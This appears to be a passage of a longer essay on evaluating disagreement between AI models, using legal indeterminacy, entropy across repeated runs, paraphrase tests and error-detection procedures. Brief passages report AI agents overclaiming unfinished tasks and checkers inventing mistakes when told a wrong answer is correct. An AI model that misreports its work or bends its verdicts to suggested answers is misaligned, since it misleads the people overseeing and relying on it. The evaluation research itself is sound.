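In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the justices of the US Supreme Court disagreed about whether an ambiguous statute always has one correct reading. For forty years, courts had accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of such a statute. The majority ended this practice, holding that every statute, "no matter how impenetrable", has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, described some ambiguities as places where "Congress's instructions have run out". In her view, choosing a reading is then more a matter of policy than of law, and an agency may properly do it. Both sides knew that statutes can be very hard to interpret, but only the dissent concluded that some questions about them are open.

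Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends the majority's view and extends it to nearly all American cases, leaving aside matters such as scheduling and the choice of remedy. He compares three requests. If you tell someone to pick any number from one to twenty, no pick is correct. If you tell them to guess which number a random generator has produced, there is a correct number, but they have no way to find it. If you ask them how many squares a full team of chess pieces occupies, they can work out from the rules of chess that the answer is sixteen. In the terms used for moral questions, the first is a case of normative indeterminacy and the second an extreme case of evidential underdetermination. Capps thinks legal questions resemble the third, though the answer may be so hard to work out that a judge can make only a slightly educated guess.

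Capps's positive argument starts from judges who decided close cases by tossing a coin and received official sanctions for it. If the law gave no answer in those cases, it is hard to see what legal duty the judges broke. The philosopher Joseph Raz suggested a duty to choose the morally best outcome, but Capps replies that such a duty would itself be part of the law and would lead to a result. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because a judge might have a duty to weigh both sides carefully even if they turn out to be evenly balanced. That duty wouldn't explain, however, why a judge who has found a tie after weighing them may not then toss a coin.

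Capps next considers balancing tests, one of the features of law that supposedly leave questions open. American courts weigh the burden that an election rule places on voters against the government's reasons for it. A law that keeps polling places open from 6:00 a.m. to 9:00 p.m. should clearly survive, while one that closes them at 6:01 a.m. should not. Many philosophers would put a zone between these extremes in which neither side outweighs the other, as Chang does with options that are "on a par". Capps thinks it at least plausible that the balance tips at some exact closing time, which nobody can know. A zone doesn't remove the oddity of one minute making the difference, because it has two edges, each as sharp as the single line it replaces, and further zones around the edges only create more edges.

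He treats vague words the same way, consistent with the epistemic account of vagueness. But his argument shows only that his opponents also need sharp lines, not that the tipping point exists. It also gives an evaluator little practical help, because nobody can locate the line and so the evaluator can't tell which of two models is on the right side of it.

Ambiguity can be hard to resolve in a statute because we normally settle the meaning of an ambiguous sentence by asking what the speaker intended, and a legislature with hundreds of members may have had no common intention. Silence is also a problem, as when Congress lists four factors for deciding whether a use of copyrighted work is fair but doesn't state their relative weights. When two rules contradict each other, Capps points to priority rules, which limit or cancel one of them.

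Some rules give judges discretion by stating only that they "may" do something. Capps argues that judges still have a legal duty to use this discretion for the common good, so the law still governs how they decide. He admits that this may seem to achieve little, since judges must still rely on their own views about policy. His opponents mostly agree that judges should decide in roughly this way, and deny only that the duty is a legal one.

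### Decisions without answers

Capps also argues that even if all these features did leave gaps, legal systems would still produce decisions, because they contain closure rules that apply when the other rules do not settle a case. For example, under the rule of lenity, a court resolves an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. The most general closure rule is the burden of persuasion, under which a party loses unless it shows that its position is correct.

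Suppose a town bans yellow houses and sues the owner of a house whose color is on the border between yellow and orange. If it is neither true nor false that the house is yellow, the town can't show that it is, and the owner wins. Critics object that it may be unclear who bears the burden of proof. Capps answers that in American law it falls by default on whoever asks the court to act, and he can't think of a case in which this default would fail. On a rival theory of vagueness, however, a borderline house is both yellow and not yellow, so the town can show that it is yellow and wins.

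Closure rules explain how courts can always reach a decision, but they don't settle what color the house is. Similarly, American courts commonly read an ambiguous insurance policy in the customer's favor, which can decide who pays without deciding whether a trampoline is landscaping. An evaluator should therefore ask the models separately who wins and whether the term applies. Asking only who wins would miss the disagreement between two models that both favor the owner of the house, one because it considers the house orange and the other because it considers the color borderline.

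Moral questions have no agreed burden of persuasion. In the footbridge case, one could presume that an act is permissible until somebody shows that it is wrong, or that killing is wrong until somebody justifies it. The first presumption favors Gemini's answer and the second favors the other four models' answer, so choosing a presumption would largely repeat the original dispute.

### Why votes and forecasts don't count the easy cases

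Evaluators cannot reliably recognize open legal questions by how often judges disagree. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Joshua Fischman showed in 2021 that dissent rates do not identify the share of easy cases in appellate courts. Judges who share an outlook may vote together on a question that the law leaves open, and a judge may dissent from a correct ruling by mistake. As Dworkin points out, a dissenting judge also argues that one side has the better case, so a split decision does not mean that the judges consider the question open. Experiments that test models on split appellate decisions need to account for this.

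Hard cases should be overrepresented in court, because the parties can usually save money by settling when the law clearly favors one side. Yet judges tend to report that only a small minority of their cases are hard.

Lera and colleagues tried another way to measure difficulty, by forecasting how lawsuits end. They used 102,721 civil cases from 12 US states and trained a model to predict at each filing whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record at that point. The model was right for 61% of the filings in later cases, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one filing in twenty received such a prediction.

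The researchers also compared this model with a simpler one that lacked the text of the filings, the results of similar cases, and the records of the judges and law firms. When the two models disagreed about the most predictable filings, the fuller one was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. When they disagreed about the least predictable filings, they were right about equally often. Forecasts also didn't become more certain as a case of a given length went on. These results would be expected if the law left the hardest cases open. But Lera and colleagues note that evidence missing from the record, such as what the parties know privately, would have the same effect, and that their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

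They suggest that the share of nearly certain forecasts is a lower bound on the share of legally easy cases. Even this is doubtful, because an outcome can be predictable for reasons other than law. A defendant may never appear, or, as Leiter notes, a judge's known prejudice may make the result predictable. Agreement between models is ambiguous evidence in the same way. Five models might give the same answer because it is the only defensible one, or because they learned from similar data.

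### What depends on a court's authority

In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only once the "legal toolkit is empty" and the question still has no single right answer. Similarly, an evaluator should call a question open only after applying the text, its purpose and any rules of interpretation, and should then be able to say which considerations support each answer.

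AI systems can't give their answers the binding effect of a court ruling. A court's decision binds the parties even if it is wrong, and lower courts must treat a governing precedent as correct in later cases. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". Dworkin's theory leaves little room for this kind of finality. His ideal judge, Hercules, works out the right answer alone and doesn't need to persuade anybody. *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (Dorf on Law, 2013) grants that this may be correct in theory but considers it largely beside the point.

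Because rulings have this force, they are a risky source of answer keys. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) discusses the European Court of Human Rights, where a panel of seven judges hears most cases and a Grand Chamber of seventeen reviews a few, sometimes reaching a different result. An unreviewed judgment settles the dispute between the parties, but nobody can know whether the Grand Chamber would have agreed. In the paper's tests, models trained on the unreviewed judgments as they stood predicted Grand Chamber rulings no better than chance. Models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings did somewhat better, though the test covered just 34 cases and the scores varied widely.

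An evaluator who marks Gemini's footbridge verdict as wrong doesn't settle the matter by doing so, and the mark is only as sound as the reasons for it. Developers have some limited authority, because they can amend a model specification and so decide what counts as compliance. OpenAI could settle what its specification requires by stating whether its models should write a science curriculum that leaves out evolution, but it couldn't make pushing the stranger right or wrong by amending the specification.

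## Checking that the models hold stable answers to the same question

A single pair of conflicting answers doesn't establish that two models disagree. Either model might give the opposite answer on the next run, or the two might have read the question differently. An evaluator should check for both possibilities before looking for a mistake or a reason to call the question open.

The evaluator asks each model the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, then rewords it and reverses the order of the options. Next, the evaluator adds any missing facts and the standard the answer should apply. For the footbridge case, this would include specifying whether the question is about permission or duty. The evaluator then asks the completed question as many times as before and compares the new answers with the old ones.

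### Repeating the question

Suppose an evaluator asks models A and B 20 times each whether an act is permissible. Some of the variation in the 40 answers may come from a difference between the models, and some from each model's own wavering. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, can separate the two. If a model answers "permit" with probability p, the entropy of its answer in bits is

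H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of a model's answers is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer, and has a maximum of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. A model that answers "permit" in 19 of 20 runs has an entropy of 0.29 bits, as does one that answers "permit" in 1 of 20.

Suppose model A answers "permit" in 19 of its 20 answers and model B in only one of its 20. Half of the 40 answers are then "permit", so their total entropy is 1 bit, and you could guess a randomly drawn answer no better than chance. You could guess much better if you knew which model gave it, because each model's own answers have an entropy of only 0.29 bits. Knowing the model therefore removes 0.71 bits of uncertainty, which is the part of the entropy due to differences between the models.

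If A answers "permit" 12 times out of 20 and B 8 times, the total entropy is again 1 bit, but each model's own answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Only 0.03 bits come from differences between the models. Two identical models would show about 0.02 bits on average, since two samples of 20 rarely match exactly. An evaluator who took one answer from each model would find a conflict 52% of the time, but two answers from the same model would conflict 48% of the time. A and B barely disagree, and the evaluator should ask why each model's answers are split so evenly.

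| "Permit" answers from A | "Permit" answers from B | Total entropy | Within the models | Between the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

In the last row, A has a settled answer and B has none, which a single run from each model would hide completely.

Twenty runs can still miss some wavering, because a model that gives the other answer 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of giving the same answer in all 20. Evaluators often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each piece of text, to zero. Answers can still vary at that setting, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest this may be because different servers round numbers slightly differently. A zero temperature can also hide how close a decision was, because a model that leans only slightly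 toward "permit" may give that answer every time. Evaluators should therefore also sample at the ordinary temperature to find out how strongly the model leans.

### What wavering reveals about the question

The experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggests that the consistency of a model's answers is not a reliable guide to whether a question is open. Their 500 questions come from decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's model o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, changed the names, and left out how the court ruled. Each of the three models then had to choose a winner in each of its 20 runs. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to about a tenth of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to about half.

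The models mostly wavered on different questions, whereas they should have wavered on the same ones if the questions themselves were the cause. A model's stability is the share of runs in which it gives its most frequent answer. The correlation between two models' stability was only 0.12 to 0.18, so one model's stability accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in another's. All three models wavered on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their wavering were unrelated. Some questions do seem to make every model waver, but a single model's wavering is weak evidence that the question is the cause.

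A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. One of the 24 questions was about commercial speech, which the government may restrict only as far as necessary to serve its interest. All three models sometimes found that a restriction met this standard and sometimes that it didn't. A model might behave this way on an underdetermined question, but the behavior doesn't prove that the question is underdetermined. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had told o1 to present both sides' arguments with equal strength, which may have made some cases look closer than they were.

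The court rulings don't settle the matter either. Each model agreed with the court 46% to 54% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, while any two models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time. The models may have agreed because the summaries accidentally favored one side, or because similar training data gave them the same tendencies. Suttle and Lillis (2026) use the same questions in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* to test how newer models respond to advocates. They treat a dissent as a sign that competent experts can disagree, which is safer than concluding that the law has no answer.

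The three models date from 2024, and some newer ones are much steadier, at least on narrower tasks. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judgments such as whether a text was toxic or a response safe, using items chosen to be difficult. The researchers repeated the question, added a meaningless string of 64 characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had left part of a task undone, deciding whether the agent admitted this, omitted it or claimed otherwise. When asked to judge each case eight times, it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases.

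Models' answers vary more on more open-ended tasks. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), researchers had a model extract the legal issues from 50 court judgments, then ran it again with identical settings. The two sets of issues matched at 78.3%, where 100% would mean they were the same. Two human experts reached 88.1%. None of these studies reran the 500 legal questions, so they don't show how much newer models have improved on them. The results suggest that an evaluator should measure stability on the question at hand instead of relying on a model's general record.

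A vote across several models is more informative than one model's repeated answers. The Meta researchers tested what predicts which verdicts a judge will abandon when challenged. The size of the majority among the nine models was the best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for a judge's consistency over repeated runs and 0.37 for its consistency when the arguments swapped places. The researchers suggest that the items that split the nine models may be contested or ambiguous. But the models changed their verdicts most on whether a person or an AI had written a text, and the researchers knew the right answer to every one of those questions. Instability there reflects thin evidence, so instability can't distinguish evidential underdetermination from normative indeterminacy.

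Stable answers can still be wrong, because repeating a question exposes random mistakes but not those a model makes on every run. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on classifying contract terms. One model gave the same label on every run for 24 of 30 items and another did so for 25, but three and four of those labels, respectively, were wrong.

People's disagreement about a question doesn't show that it is open. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and language models what it was. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and models 88% of the time. Models with different training and different prompts consistently gave the same answer. Each contract had contained a definite term, and the rest of the text usually indicated what it was, although legal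 scholars often assume that a judge who fills such a gap has little to go on except policy.

The models were right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual, which was worse than their performance otherwise. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work. Several models can therefore agree on the customary term even when the contract departed from custom. If two models agree on how to fill such a gap, the evaluator can alter a related clause and see whether their answers change. When Arbel and Hoffman did this, the predictions shifted in the direction the altered clause implied.

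### Rewording the question and reversing the options

A model can consistently give one answer to a question and, when the question is reworded, consistently give the opposite answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested five small open models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Rewording a question while keeping the facts and the legal authority the same changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, which is only four to seven verdicts per model because each was tested on about 30 cases. Changing the authority changed more verdicts, 31.0% to 58.6%, as expected if the models were using the law.

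Similar worries have arisen in legal interpretation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes a study in which Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios and measured how the models' preference between two readings shifted. Arbel and Hoffman quote Choi's conclusion that such judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing".

A paraphrase can also change the question. The Meta researchers avoided paraphrases because a small change of wording can matter a great deal when a model is applying a written policy. "May you push the stranger?" and "Is it acceptable to push the stranger?" are probably the same question, but "Should you push the stranger?" is a different one. Before using a set of paraphrases, the evaluator should have someone who hasn't seen the models' answers check that every version means the same thing.

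The evaluator also has to compare the effect of rewording with the effect of plain repetition. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, repeating the question unchanged altered 6 to 9 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 90 labels. Changing the number or order of labels it had to produce altered 7 in one comparison and 5 in another, so these results don't show that the model was sensitive to the format.

A method from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison precise. The researchers gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice, with 687 scenarios that had a clearly preferable action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither action was clearly better, such as whether to tell a white lie. They put each scenario in six forms by combining three templates with two orders of the options. The templates asked the model to answer A or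 B, to repeat its preferred action, or to say whether it preferred one action to the other. They sampled several answers to each form at a temperature of 1.

They then calculated the entropy of a model's answers within each form, averaged it over the six forms, and separately measured how much the answers differed between forms. The arithmetic is the same as for models A and B, with forms in place of models. A model that always picks the first option has an entropy of 0 on each form, so it looks fully decided. But half of its answers overall are "permit", so its total entropy is 1 bit, all of it between forms. Such a model has no stable answer for another model to disagree with. If most of the entropy is within forms, the model is undecided however the evaluator asks the question.

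Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, which is encouraging for using uncertainty as a guide. But some were uncertain even in clear scenarios, partly because the wording affected their answers. Others had firm preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, and GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed especially strongly with each other. These models are now old, but the result shows that models can confidently give the same answer to a question even when people see no clearly better answer.

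Scherrer and colleagues kept their wordings neutral, whereas *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of leading prompts drawn from controversies described on Wikipedia. For example, the model is asked in one prompt to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and in the other why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development. A judge model compares the two responses, and the final score runs from 0 for complete contradiction to 100 for a consistent position.

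The chat models scored between 7 and 69. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, while GPT-4.1 scored 23 and GPT-5's chat version 19. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, because a model that refuses both prompts counts as fully consistent. Refusals can't explain all of it, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 6.7% of prompts. But in another 23.5% of its responses, it said it lacked the information to take a side, so some of its consistency comes from not taking a position.

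A low score is also ambiguous, because "Explain why you believe" sounds like a request to argue a case. A model that writes a good essay for each side may be following instructions without having changed its view. The prompts still show how easily a leading question produces the answer it suggests. If the evaluator's question about an inheritance tax begins "Explain why it is unfair", the two models' answers will depend more on how each handles such requests than on its view of the tax.

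### Finding out which question each model answered

Two models that interpret a question differently without saying so can each repeat their own answer 19 times out of 20. The entropy calculation would then give a difference of 0.71 bits between them, the same as it would for a real disagreement.

This happens easily because models rarely point out that a question is ambiguous. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 factual questions in three versions. One version had a single right answer, another accepted any of several right answers, and the third left out a detail needed to answer it, such as which building the question was about. Five models asked for the missing detail in 0% to 3.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, the strongest of them, answered about 95% of the single-answer questions correctly but never asked for clarification. The prompt probably contributed,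 since it demanded one short sentence containing only the answer. An evaluator who demands a yes or no creates the same problem.

Measures of uncertainty also mislead in opposite directions. When a question has four equally good answers, a model that has learned all four may give each a probability of 25%, so every answer looks doubtful although all are correct. When a question is ambiguous, the model may consistently answer one reading of it, so its answer looks certain. Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 such measures by how well they separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a model how confident it was scored 0.61 on questions with one right answer but 0.26 on those with several.

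It may help to estimate ambiguity separately. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a program to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to correct the estimated chance of error. Their example is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. Because the model's answers varied, a method using only entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error. Adding the ambiguity signal lowered the estimate to 0.0%.

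The correction improved the prediction of errors across several models and datasets, but the ambiguity signal is weak. Given an ambiguous question and a clear one, the program rated the ambiguous one higher about 73% of the time at best. It rated the Pac-Man question 0.53 for ambiguity and a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet 0.44. Such a signal can improve results over thousands of questions, but an evaluator with a single disputed question would do better to ask the models to state their interpretations of it.

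*What Is a Clarification?*, by Tang, Tomov and colleagues, offers a more direct test. A good clarification must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a valid answer to the original question. If the original question is who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film *The Jungle Book*?" passes. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" fails because its one answer doesn't answer the question about the snake. Two clarifications with the same answer count as the same reading, even if they are worded differently.

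In one method, the evaluator prompts a model to list the plausible answers to a question and to write a clarified question for each. The model then answers each clarified question several times independently. If it consistently gives the original answer, the evaluator concludes that the model can connect that answer to a definite reading of the question. This finds only the readings that the model comes up with, so the evaluator should collect readings from both models.

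With two models, A and B, the evaluator can also have each write out its interpretation of the question, then have the other answer that version. Suppose A interprets the footbridge question as whether pushing is permissible, and B interprets it as whether pushing is a duty. If both models answer yes to A's version and no to B's, their apparent disagreement came from interpreting the original question differently.

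The exchange is harder for moral questions, because there is no agreed list of valid answers to check a clarification against. A model might rewrite the question as "Is pushing permissible, given that one should always save the most lives?" This has a clear answer, but it assumes the principle in dispute. The evaluator has to read each clarification and reject any that adds a premise the person asking could not have taken for granted.

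The evaluator needs the same care when supplying missing facts and a standard. If two models disagree about raising an inheritance tax, the evaluator can name the country, give the current rate and supply one estimate of the tax's effect on saving. If the models then agree, the dispute was probably about those facts. In the trampoline case, the evaluator should say whether "landscaping" has its ordinary meaning or the meaning a court would give it in an insurance policy.

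When two models may be disagreeing about which moral standard is right, the evaluator can ask both what follows if only the number of lives matters, and then what follows if one may never kill a person as a means to saving others. If they agree both times but still split on the original question, they interpret the case the same way and differ about which principle should govern it. The evaluator should then leave the original question unchanged, because adding either principle would produce agreement by deciding the dispute in advance.

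## Searching for a mistake in the facts or the reasoning

Once repeated runs show that two models consistently give opposite answers to the same question, the evaluator can look for a mistake in either answer. It is best to check the facts first, then the citations, the steps of the argument, any considerations the argument leaves out, and finally whether the model applies the same standard to similar cases. The early checks depend least on the evaluator's own moral or legal views.

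### What each check can show

The evaluator asks both models to list the factual claims behind their answers and compares the lists. Where the lists differ, for example on how an inheritance tax affects saving, the evaluator checks the claims against the best studies, corrects any false one and asks the original question again. If the answer changes, the dispute was about facts, as many moral disputes are. If it doesn't, the model has other reasons for its answer, and the evaluator needs to check those too. If the studies conflict, neither model has made a mistake on this point, and the dispute may be a case of evidential underdetermination.

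Models can also get facts wrong when the question supplies them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one because it used starting data from a published paper instead of the data specified in the problem.

The evaluator should check the citations next. If a model cites a court decision that doesn't exist, its claim is unsupported but may still be true, so the evaluator should look for a real source. A real source that doesn't apply is harder to notice. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a problem on which GPT-5.6-Sol, in three of four attempts, copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. A model answering a legal question would make the same mistake if it relied on a case decided under a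 differently worded statute.

An invalid step shows that the argument fails as written, but the conclusion may still be true. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three models had written to 79 hard physics questions, and looked for the first false step in each. Of these solutions, 107 contained a false step, and 24 of those still reached the right answer. In 22 of the 24, the false step was in a side remark, in an attempt the model abandoned or repaired, or in a calculation that didn't affect the result. In the other two, the model was lucky. The evaluator should therefore repair the step and check whether the conclusion still follows.

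A model can also reason correctly about most of a question and ignore the rest. In all four attempts at one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted that a material was superconducting, overlooking the case in which electrons can't move between sites, which the question explicitly allowed. In a legal question, the overlooked part might be an exception in the statute. The evaluator can point out the exception and ask again. If the model keeps its answer and explains why the exception doesn't matter, it may only be giving the exception less weight than the other model does. If it changes its answer, it may have overlooked the exception, or it may have changed its answer only because it was challenged. To tell these apart, the evaluator can raise an irrelevant point in a separate conversation and see whether the model changes its answer then too.

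Finally, the evaluator compares the model's answers across similar cases, as with GPT-5.5's answers about the lever and the footbridge. The model should state its principle before it sees the second case, so that it can't tailor the principle to fit. If its answers conflict and it can't name a relevant difference between the cases, it has to give up one of the answers or the principle. The conflict doesn't show which of these is wrong, or that the other model is right.

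### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Yeadon and colleagues also gave eight models the solutions, without the correct answers, and asked whether each solution contained a mistake. Claude Fable 5 caught 73% of the faulty solutions and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-72B, a much weaker model, caught 34% of the faulty solutions and wrongly flagged 26% of the sound ones.

If a mistake is 50% likely beforehand, the probability falls to about 22% when Fable 5 finds nothing and rises to about 95% when it reports a mistake. For Qwen2.5-72B, the corresponding probabilities are about 47% and 57%, so the evaluator learns very little from the weaker checker either way. These figures apply to physics, and a checker may well do worse on moral arguments, where it is less clear what counts as a false step. Even in physics, a review by physicists and an independent review by AI models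 agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained a mistake.

Checkers are also easily misled by false claims about which answer is correct. When the researchers gave checkers solutions with wrong answers and said those answers were known to be correct, Fable 5 flagged 19% of the solutions, down from 83% when it had no answer to compare. When they gave seven checkers sound solutions but presented a different, wrong answer as correct, false alarms rose by an average of 58 percentage points. In most of the new false alarms, the checker blamed a specific step in the middle of the argument. An evaluator should therefore not tell a checker which of two answers is supposed to be right, because the checker may invent a mistake in the other.

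### Mistakes in the answer key

Even when a question has a definite answer, the official solution may be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of those answers wrong, but the experts who supplied the problems re-examined them and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra was right in all of these cases. Such a review can still miss errors that the model and the official solution share.

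Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent failures on six physics tests. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was wrong, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, often because it was written in a different form. Only 19, or 6%, were mistakes by the model. That share may not hold for apparent failures in general. For four of the tests, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, and a strong model is especially likely to be marked wrong every time when the reference answer is wrong.

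Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous because they left out a convention, so they had several correct answers. One asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two standard definitions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because its answer key assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, when one million is just as standard. Naming the convention gives each of these questions a single answer. Before marking a model wrong, the evaluator should check both its answer and the key against what the question states.

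### Asking people to judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, devised a procedure, VariErr, that looks for mistakes without an answer key, which makes it a candidate for questions like the footbridge case. They tested it on a standard language task in which people read a short passage and decide whether a second statement is true, false or neither, given the passage. It has three steps:

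1. Four annotators label the same 500 items. They may choose more than one label for an item, and they write a one-sentence explanation for each label they choose. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four people see all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names. They judge whether each explanation makes sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgments.
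3. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepts their own explanation. A single explanation that its author still accepts is enough to save the label.

In one item, the passage says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the passage gives no maximum price, and both later stood by this. Another answered "true" and another "false", but both later rejected their own explanations, so their labels count as errors.

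The annotators gave 878 different labels to the 500 items, and 129 of these (15%) turned out to be errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, so removing the errors left a good deal of legitimate disagreement.

The procedure treats an annotator's answer as an error if the annotator changes their mind about it, but the answer may still be right. In the newspaper example, two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for "false" even though its author had withdrawn it. The procedure also misses errors when annotators stand by bad reasons.

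The researchers then tested whether software could find the 129 errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when the errors are nearer the top. A random ranking scores 14.7. The best of the conventional methods, which track how a small model learns each label, scored 22.8. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, scored 31.3, and ranking by the other annotators' judgments scored 46.5. But GPT-4's 100 most suspicious labels included 46 errors, almost as many as the 47 in the top 100 of the ranking based on annotators' judgments.

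Just counting how many of the four annotators chose a label scored 40.8. This score partly follows from how an error is defined, since a label with only one explanation becomes an error as soon as one person changes their mind. The score is no reason to assume that a model is wrong because it is alone in its answer.

These results are from 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) followed up with *EVADE*, in which four open models wrote the explanations as well as judging them. The best average precision was 26.8. They also trained small models to predict how 100 crowdworkers would label other items. The predictions got worse when the labels marked as errors in VariErr were removed from the training data, which may mean that some of those labels were reasonable.

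*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) extends the search for errors to labels for emotion and morality. A language model sees a text with its existing label among other examples, then labels the text again. If the new label is different, it replaces the old one. This is risky for disputed moral questions because it treats the model's opinion as the correction.

### How much disagreement is error

Developers also train models on preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) write in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that over 30% of the items in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that under a quarter of these cases are pure annotation error. They cite *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reports disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2.

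The figure of a quarter isn't in the original study, which reports that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Xu and colleagues seem to have treated the rest as the most that error could explain. But a disagreement can have several causes, so one that is partly about length may also involve a slip. The study's "errors" category, which covers 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, refers to mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which annotators may overlook or consider more or less serious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also worked out the causes by reading a few hundred examples themselves, without asking the annotators for their reasons. Their evidence suggests that most of this disagreement isn't carelessness, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate.

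Such a rate also wouldn't carry over to other kinds of question. If a model and the answer key disagree about a well-posed physics problem, at least one of them is wrong. But two people may disagree about which of two answers on gold and silver necklaces is better just because one of them prefers the 53-word answer to the 356-word one. Moral and legal questions can resemble either case. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) warn of a circular argument in which people take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

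### Using the procedure on two models

An evaluator could adapt VariErr to two models. This version is untested, since Zuo and colleagues had each model judge only its own explanations.

In the first round, the evaluator asks each model to list the verdicts on the footbridge case that it considers defensible and to give a one-sentence reason for each. The question must allow a model to list just one verdict. In the second round, the evaluator starts new conversations and shows each model all the reasons from both models, in random order and without saying which model gave them. The model judges whether each reason supports the verdict it was given for and whether it makes that verdict defensible. These are separate judgments because someone who thinks pushing is wrong can still agree that one death instead of five is a reason to push. The evaluator repeats the second round several times because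 a model may reject a reason once by chance.

If a model consistently rejects all its own reasons for a verdict, the evaluator can treat that verdict as an error. If both models call both verdicts defensible, this is some evidence that the question is underdetermined, unless they would accept almost any reason. The evaluator can test for that by adding some bad reasons, such as that the stranger looks poor. If each model accepts only its own reasons, the dispute isn't settled, but the evaluator knows which reasons the models disagree about.

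The fact that a model accepts its own reasons is weak evidence that they are good. In the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, three of the four models produced explanations for all three labels on every item, while people explained an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models also rated an explanation higher when it appeared alone. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own explanations an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when they appeared one at a time, but 0.65 when all of its explanations for an item appeared together. The evaluator should therefore always show the model the competing reasons side by side.

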